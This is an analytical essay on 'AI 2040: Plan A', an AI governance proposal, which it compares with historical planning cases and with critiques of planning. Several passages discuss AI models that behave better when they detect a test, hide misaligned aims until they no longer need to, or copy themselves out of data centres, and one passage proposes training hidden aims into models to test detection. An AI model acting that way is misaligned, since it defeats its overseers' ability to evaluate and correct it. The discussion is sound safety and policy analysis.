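The dates are the least binding part of the plan. Alexander says the team would recommend going slower or faster if the evidence called for it, and would give AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure of their work. 80,000 Hours likewise reports that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. One author told a reader that the plan would also work with weaker forms of transparency than full publication of research.

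"AI 2040: Plan A" starts with an international deal, but by late July Kokotajlo had come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. In August his team suggested several ways to begin. One would require companies to reserve at least 70 per cent of their compute for serving customers, and another would let them automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

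The opening steps leave much less room to change course. Within about two years, governments would search for nearly every advanced chip, halt training and require companies to publish their most valuable secrets. They could lift the halt but could not make published research secret again. A reader of the reply to Krier observed that someone could reasonably think the plan commits governments to too much at the start, even if it later gives them more room to experiment.

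### Settling disputes between governments

Krier thinks the plan settles too much in advance. The blogger 1a3orn complains in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) that the plan leaves the most important questions open. The plan describes in detail how the two countries would watch and threaten each other, but hardly describes how they would decide what to ban.

1a3orn's main example comes from the scenario, in which a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before its release and rely on it staying much the same afterwards. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after they shout and make threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. In general, countries ban whatever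 most of them consider unsafe, with each one's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

Most treaties are meant to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to let a government win a case it would lose on power alone. 1a3orn doubts that either country would put its most valuable investments within a rival's reach without knowing how the two would settle disputes, and asks whether the goal is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

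One author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly accept a better design. He thought openness, deterrence and case-by-case bargaining would still be a big improvement on the present. 1a3orn replied that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign.

This answer is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it does not explain how to get governments to agree. It is also hard to see which procedure the United States and China would both accept. If only those two vote, they can deadlock, and if other countries break the tie, both lose control. Plan A may lack these rules because nobody knows what they should be.

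The bargaining over who gains from the deal is just as difficult. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like Plan A because its companies could study American algorithms and would have time to catch up. Those are the terms most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040: Plan A* suggests one concrete compromise, in which the United States gets 35 per cent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. Inspectors can check whether countries are keeping to these shares, but they cannot make China content with a smaller share than the United States gets.

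China may also feel less need for a deal than Plan A assumes. 1a3orn doubts that China will fall far behind, and notes that it already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. A Plan A author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but China would then have less reason to sign. The best time for a deal would be when both countries feared losing, and that might not last long.

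### Ngo on selective optimism

Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts, objects to the plan's form. He calls it an "optimistic forecast", which mixes what the authors want with what they consider realistic, so readers cannot easily tell the two apart. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the handover of control starts in 2040. Ngo thinks that most people could not understand and agree to such a change so quickly. He cannot tell whether the authors like this pace or have given up hope of a slower one.

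Ngo advised removing every date after the deal begins, because the right pace depends on how research goes and what voters want, but the plan has 2040 in its title. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz lists the five ideas he expects most people to take away from the plan, including that things will still move very fast, with superintelligence by 2040. The date seems to be sticking in people's minds, even though the authors consider it provisional.

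Other critics call the plan's optimism selective, because it works hard to make China's behaviour believable but assumes that American leaders will choose well. The international body in the scenario also keeps making decisions that the plan endorses, and 1a3orn asks whether this is a prediction or only a hope. Alexander says that AI forecasting tools are supposed to help by showing voters and politicians where each policy would lead.

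In their reply to Krier, the authors admit they wish they had separated description from recommendation more clearly, and they have written a supplement on their assumptions. Lifland's 72 per cent is also more cautious than the story, because it is a median across better and worse ways of carrying out the plan. But writing a detailed story mainly reveals contradictions. It cannot show how often a real government would choose well at each step, because the writer decides what the government does.

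### More compute when the race resumes

Plan A could make a later race more dangerous. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if countries stop on the brink of automating AI research but keep building data centres, they will have 10 or even 100 times as much compute when they start again, and AI would then advance faster than if they had never paused. The plan's own figures suggest an even larger increase, from 280 million H100-equivalents to 60 billion, which is more than 200 times as much.

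The threat to destroy new data centres is meant to prevent this. Carrying it out would return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal. 1a3orn sees several weaknesses in the threat. Experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A country whose economy depended less on chips might destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. An unstable leader might do so for no good reason.

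The threat may also become less believable over time. By 2035 AI and robots would be doing most of the work, so a government that destroyed its rival's compute could expect to lose much of its own economy to retaliation. It might well tolerate a suspicious experiment instead, and a rival that guessed this could cheat in small steps. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, but hospitals and farms do not depend on missiles as they would on compute.

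Tom Davidson, whose criticism the authors called constructive, has also written about the plan in an essay at Forethought. A reader commented to ask whether governments should slow chip production as well. That would leave fewer chips to destroy if the deal failed, but it would also help anyone with hidden chips, because a secret project would fall behind more slowly. The authors' confidence that 1.5 per cent of today's chips will not matter depends on the rest of the world building many more.

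### Regulators who have to be good

Several critics doubt that governments are competent enough to carry out Plan A. Regulators would have to decide year after year whether a model is safe, which methods to ban and when to raise the ceiling. They would also have to judge safety cases, the written arguments that a system will not cause a catastrophe, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell a good one from a bad one. One critic doubts that the plan makes sense without surprisingly good government. Krier questions whether the plan is realistic about the Chinese state, since it would require the Chinese public to be able to see what regulators are doing and why.

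"AI 2040: Plan A" accepts that bad regulation is the most likely way for the plan to fail, and proposes publishing research as the main remedy. A regulator who wants to understand the newest models has to ask the companies that build them. If the research were public, competitors and academics could point out what those companies had left out. But someone in government would still have to understand their warnings and act on them, and ministers ignored clear warnings from critics of the groundnut scheme.

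A competent regulator could cause a different problem, because governments would be able to monitor most of what people ask AI systems to do. According to 1a3orn, the plan allows only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that verifiably keep no record of their customers' requests, a millionth of the 100 billion allowed for services that may keep everything. If people use AI for most work and politics by then, very little would remain private.

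The author who replied to 1a3orn said that the plan would work with a much larger private share, and that a race would make surveillance worse. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, rejects the claim that tracking chips amounts to an Orwellian dystopia. He is probably right about tracking, since a government can know where a chip is without knowing what its users are asking. But 1a3orn is worried about governments monitoring the requests, and a larger private share would be a sensible change to the plan.

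### MIRI's alternative

MIRI, which looked into long-range planning in 2013, proposed a simpler deal in 2025. Its draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people could build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. MIRI acknowledges that the world would forgo some benefits of AI and that the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and some controls could help authoritarian governments, though MIRI considers that risk smaller than under present policies.

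Plan A and MIRI's plan both depend on inspecting chips. Plan A would publish AI research and keep training better models, up to the level of the best human experts, whereas MIRI's plan would stop the dangerous parts of that research and keep AI well below that level.

"AI 2040: Plan A" discusses a similar halt, called Plan S, and says it might be better than Plan A. A rule against training powerful models is easier to understand than a ceiling that rises every year, so regulators are less likely to get it wrong. Under Plan A, regulators who raised the ceiling a little too far could cause the catastrophe they were trying to prevent. A halt would postpone that decision for years.

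Lifland still prefers Plan A, mainly because he expects deals to break down. If a deal collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent that time getting help from increasingly capable AI. Under a halt, they would have had the same amount of time but made less progress on alignment before the race resumed. Critics reply that today's AI is not good at the most important parts of alignment research, and that somewhat better AI may not be either. If so, Plan A would carry the extra risk without providing much help.

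Cheating also matters more under a halt. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be insignificant beside the open projects of Plan A, but it could slowly become the most advanced in the world if everyone else had stopped. Lifland thinks a halt should eventually end, probably within 30 to 100 years, because of this danger and others such as nuclear war. But if a deal were very unlikely to break down, he would consider the two plans close in value, and a halt might be better.

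## What the cases share and where AI differs

The record of other large plans offers a way to check Krier's comparison of Plan A to the worst kind of central planning. The table shows each plan's ratings for the four kinds of failure, and for whether the people in charge could see errors in time to act, whether the people under the plan could leave or refuse, and whether anyone could change the plan. The ratings for Plan A are forecasts.

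| Plan | Lost local knowledge | Unforeseen adaptation | Blocked feedback | Outdated premise | Errors visible in time | People could leave | Plan could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundnut scheme | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | barely |
| Tanzanian villages | yes | partly | yes | no | no | no | barely |
| Soviet output targets | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly | no | partly |
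| China's grain quotas, 1959–60 | partly | partly | yes | yes | no | no | barely |
| Millennium Villages | partly | no | yes | no | no | yes | partly |
| Korean heavy industry | no | no | partly | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Smallpox eradication | no | partly | no | no | yes | mostly | yes |
| Chinese policy trials | no | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Thames Estuary 2100 | no | no | no | corrected | yes | yes | yes |
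| EU AI Act | no | no | partly | corrected | partly | yes | slowly |
| US chip export controls | no | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| OpenAI's Superalignment pledge | no | no | partly | no | no | yes | yes |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | no | no | no | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| **Plan A** | partly | likely | partly | likely | chips yes, models unclear | at a high price | partly |

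Blocked feedback did the most consistent damage. It was severe in all five plans at the top of the table, and minor or absent in smallpox eradication and the Thames plan. Lost local knowledge, which critics of planning discuss most, was a main cause only in the Tanzanian villages. In the other failures, somebody usually had the relevant facts or could have collected them, but the people in charge did not ask, did not believe the answer, or faced no consequences for ignoring it.

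The death toll was highest where people could not leave. Chinese villagers in 1959 could not move away, sell their grain elsewhere or vote out the officials who took it. This supports Scott's claim that force turns a bad design into a catastrophe. But Park's Korea was a dictatorship too, and its planners still depended on foreign customers who could refuse to buy.

Being able to change a plan seems to help only if planners use evidence to decide when to change it. American officials revised the chip controls repeatedly without measuring what the controls had achieved. A plan's ambition does not explain whether it succeeded, since the successful campaign to eradicate a disease worldwide had a bolder goal than the failed scheme to grow groundnuts in Tanganyika.

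These thirteen cases are not a random sample, and the pattern deserves only moderate confidence. Historians write more about disasters and triumphs than about plans that missed their targets by a fifth and then faded away. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because officials whose plan is working have less bad news to hide. And governments that stop people from leaving usually punish critics as well, so a handful of cases is too few to separate the effects of the two. A better test would have people who did not know the results rate every plan on a complete list, such as the plans of the 134 countries that had one in 2018.

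### Plan A by the same measures

On most of these measures Plan A looks more like the smallpox campaign than like Tanzania's villages. Companies would keep control of their own products, and anyone could read the published research and raise an alarm.

The plan's weakest point is probably the premise that dangerous AI needs many chips. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that completely stopping training from getting cheaper might take authoritarian-looking measures or a general economic slowdown. If training gets cheaper sooner than the plan allows for, inspectors' chip counts could be accurate but no longer useful for detecting dangerous AI.

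A government that left the deal would risk its newest data centres. Ordinary people could not leave the deal, but they could not opt out of a race either.

Plan A also includes zones similar to China's special economic zones. Governments would confine AI-driven growth to zones that every country could monitor, partly so that nobody could secretly turn a technique for curing cancer into a weapon. China used its zones to find out whether a policy worked before extending it. Plan A's zones would mainly keep dangerous activity where inspectors could see it, although people in other zones could also learn from an accident in one.

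### A hundredfold change in two years

None of the earlier planners had to steer anything that changed as fast as AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress using time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a given reliability, often 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers.

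The formula for the gap between American and Chinese models, 2^(*L*/*D*), applies here too, where *L* is a rule's lead time and *D* is the doubling time. The table shows how much the horizon grows before the rule comes into force, at METR's rate and at half that rate.

| Lead time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
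| 24 months | 100 times | 10 times |
| 36 months | 1,000 times | 32 times |

If the trend holds and lawmakers design a rule for models with a 27-hour horizon, then by the time it comes into force two years later, models will be able to do 2,700 hours of work, more than a year of full-time labour. Two years is quick for a law. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will have taken more than six years from first draft to application.

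The Thames planners decide when to act by subtracting the rise they expect during the lead time from the level they fear. For a capability that keeps doubling, regulators have to divide the dangerous level by the growth they expect during the lead time. Suppose the danger begins with models that can do a year's work, or about 2,000 hours. With a two-year lead time, regulators would have to decide when models can do about 20 hours of work, a level that public models have already passed. Cutting the lead time to six months would move the decision to about 630 hours. Governments could shorten the lead time by enacting the legal powers and training the inspectors before they know whether they will need them.

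The hundredfold figure is uncertain. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace with a 50 per cent chance of success, not how long the model can work alone. The measurements are also rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to more than 20.

The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, whereas a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even so, over two years, a 10 per cent change in the doubling time in either direction would turn a 100-fold increase into one of about 67-fold or 170-fold.

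Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A hundredfold longer horizon therefore does not mean a model is a hundred times as capable.

More seriously, the trend may not describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation estimated that on 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gap falls to about 33 times. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between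 June and October than the extrapolations implied. Critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be further ahead.

The kind of work explains part of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result.

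The steep trend is therefore a better guide to an activity like hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether an attempt worked, than to most office work. Deciding what a law should say depends heavily on judgement, so AI may speed up some of the activities regulators need to control before it does much to speed up regulation.

### Fifty trials at 2 per cent

Lindblom's small steps work only if people survive their mistakes. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that developers carry out 50 trials of increasingly capable AI, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of a failure from which nobody can recover. The chance that all 50 succeed is

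0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A Chinese county could return to the old rules after a bad trial, so a 2 per cent chance of failure would have mattered little. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing all 50 AI trials without a failure, developers would have to reduce the risk of each one to about 0.2 per cent.

The calculation treats the trials like separate rolls of a die, which may be wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit the Earth or it was not, and further measurements settled the question. They think catastrophic misalignment is a similar kind of risk. It may turn out to be zero, and research could show this.

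If the 2 per cent reflects doubt about one assumption that all the trials share, and every trial is safe if that assumption is right, the chance that all 50 succeed is 98 per cent rather than 36. Two people who agree about the danger of the next trial can therefore disagree widely about the danger of the next 50. Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the 2 per cent, because nobody has the similar past events or the precise model needed to calculate it.

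Developers can also learn from each trial. If this cut the risk of the next one by a tenth each time, their chance of getting through all 50 would be about 82 per cent. But they can learn only from failures and near misses they notice.

Plan A aims to make more mistakes survivable. Alexander describes data centres with such slow outside connections that a model would need decades to copy itself out. Researchers would deliberately create some misaligned models under tight control to see what they do, and people would be ready to bargain with any AI that escaped. The blog Planned Obsolescence sums up the purpose of the deal as learning what is scary and then not doing it. These precautions would help whichever way the risks are related, at least until somebody builds a superintelligence.

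### Counting chips and missing ideas

Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but a new training method is hard to find because it may fit in a short document. It is also hard to tell how AI is being used, since a request to look for weaknesses in a computer network may come from its owner or from a thief.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear arms control was partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are widely known and other states can match the best models within months. This is slightly overstated, since the best models still need enormous numbers of chips. But access to chips matters more for who will build next year's best model than for who will have one as good as today's.

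Outsiders struggle to assess a company's research even when the company gives them access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know that a lot is missing but cannot check it. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything, as Plan A would require, would not settle every argument.

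Governments know even less about how people misuse AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists covered. Officials can count chips, so they may come to treat them as the whole problem, much as the German foresters treated timber as the whole forest.

### Rival states, companies and models

Tanzanian farmers could hold back their crops, but they had no lawyers, lobbyists or armies. An AI plan has to bind companies and governments that have such resources. They are unlikely to be helpless in the way Scott described, and they are much better than the farmers were at finding ways around a rule, as Nvidia did with its redesigned chips.

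They also keep secrets from each other. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, an intrusion into critical American infrastructure that went unnoticed for years until 2023. Because of secrecy within each government, its own analysts may not know how much their side knows, whereas a development planner could send someone to a village to see the conditions there.

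Kokotajlo, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), compares the relationship he envisions between the United States and China to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two allies distrusted and spied on each other, but their staffs were in constant contact about their next moves. Plan A, in his view, would similarly involve hundreds of officials calling back and forth rather than a single treaty. That would make the plan easier to adjust, but the wartime allies had a clear common enemy. Washington and Beijing would first have to agree that AI was dangerous enough to be treated as one.

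Governments may also change whom a plan has to govern. A reader commenting on the launch of *AI 2040* argues that if American leaders come to believe in superintelligence, they are unlikely to leave it in private hands. The premise of a plan for regulating private companies would then be outdated almost from the start.

AI models are the least familiar subjects in these cases. A model that detects a test may behave better during it, whereas the smallpox virus did not change its behaviour when cases were counted. Soviet managers did something similar to the models when inspectors came, but their superiors knew at least roughly what a manager wanted.

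### Resilience or prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should prepare to withstand harm instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They call the second approach nonproliferation and object that it depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, a country that relied on controlling access has little else to protect it.

Resilience spreads defences across many organisations. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, wherever the customer got them. Hospitals, schools and power companies can get help finding flaws in their computers before attackers do. Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

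Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. But defenders caught up without the government having to restrict computers.

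Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies could not fix each problem as it appeared, as OpenAI presumably would after its models broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo answered that people may not see the failures in time. A capable, misaligned model might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so "we don't necessarily have a reliable, fast feedback process". He also expects developers to have to stop and redo some training runs, perhaps several times, which would take far more than a few months in total. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

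Narayanan and Kapoor see deception as an important but purely engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to catch it lying, and add further safeguards. Organisations also let a system make important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well, so they would never give that authority to a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly.

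The case for fixing problems as they arise is convincing for a model that misunderstands its instructions, but much less so for one that understands them and knows it is being tested, because such a model would pass the early tests. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether researchers can reliably detect hidden aims. An experiment could help to settle this: one team could train hidden aims into some models and not others, and a second team could try to tell which were which. They could repeat the exercise each year with more capable models. Reliable detection would strengthen the case for fixing problems as they arise, while detection that got worse as the models improved would strengthen the case for slowing down first.

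The historical cases give some support to both resilience and prevention. After the famine, China took smaller grain quotas, which protected villagers even when officials misjudged a harvest. Smallpox eradication was a successful case of worldwide prevention, but health workers could see the disease, and a failed attempt in one region did not ruin the rest of the campaign.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to prevention on grounds of liberty. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Plan A would do the first two and might do the third, depending on how the president imposed it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such controls to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of secure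 online trade.

Resilience has a practical weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money patiently, whereas a president acting alone can block a company's product. Waterston found that governments are weak at this kind of patient execution. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, July 2026), Jackson also argued for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy, but funding it is harder than recommending it.

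Despite their rhetoric, both camps want more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They disagree over measures such as releasing open-weight models, which could help defenders and prevent a few companies from dominating, but which cannot be undone. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend such measures, and they want governments to be readier to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Before encouraging such a release, a government following that advice would need to decide what would make it change course.

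### Could AI do the planning?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Hayek's argument to AI legislation and warns that people try to impose control when a problem looks new and the facts are uncertain. Planners also know least at such times. But if Hayek's objection concerns what people can know, better machines might weaken it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make this case with a model of a company that has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination from headquarters raises the value of a manager's extra effort. Let *α* be the share of that value, before any such gain, that the manager could secure alone. If headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge, central ownership is certain to be better when

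*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

With an *α* of 0.2, coordination has to make the effort at least 1.6 times as valuable. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, they should own the cafés in this model, which matches Hayek's answer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI is making such knowledge easier to transfer, for example by learning from recordings of skilled workers.

A headquarters can also have more information than it can use. If there are *N* cafés and it can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

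*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same *α*, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 6 if headquarters can handle only 20 cafés. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 1980s computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies that told each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. They also cite Walmart, which linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987. But they recognise that AI handles rare cases less well than common ones, and that local decisions may be better in turbulent times, when people have to react quickly. This matters for an AI roadmap, which would have to work in a very turbulent time.

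Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that knowledge can also travel the other way. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain does and might no longer need a head office. Goldfarb also doubts that much about whole economies can be learned from a model of one company. That doubt seems justified, because Walmart plans inside a market, where it can see its suppliers' prices and its customers can shop elsewhere if it misjudges them.

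The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People wanted it partly because it now existed, so no amount of data on their earlier wishes could have shown whether it would sell. The essay also argues that a bank manager can sense that a borrower is hiding something without being able to list the clues. This argument is weaker, since AI already does many things that people do without being able to explain how, including driving. The institute accepts this about driving but thinks that social situations are fundamentally different.

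The institute adds that an entrepreneur who bets wrongly loses some capital, while a society that abolished prices could not undo its bet. Few AI roadmaps propose abolishing prices, and Plan A would use them to allocate chips. A reader of the essay made the more relevant point that even if AI cannot plan a whole economy, it could give governments far better tools for watching and directing people, which they could use to do great harm.

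The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a different objection in Project Syndicate in 2023. Stalin had enough information when he starved five million Ukrainians, and he used it to take as much grain as he could. The famine was not the result of a miscalculation, so giving him more computing power would not have saved anyone, and it might have helped him find the last of the hidden grain.

In China, good AI could probably have given officials a usable estimate of the 1959 harvest within weeks. But it probably would not have changed Mao's mind, since he had already heard Peng's warning and dismissed him for it.

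The people under a plan would have AI too. A Soviet manager with a capable model could have written a more convincing false report. Workers who expect headquarters to record what they know and then replace them have good reason to withhold it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation could give people less reason to develop skills.

Plan A's regulators would eventually have very capable AI to advise them. But they would need the best advice at the start, when two governments decide whether to halt training and make companies publish their secrets. They would have to make those decisions with models that are still weak on questions of judgement, according to METR's tests.
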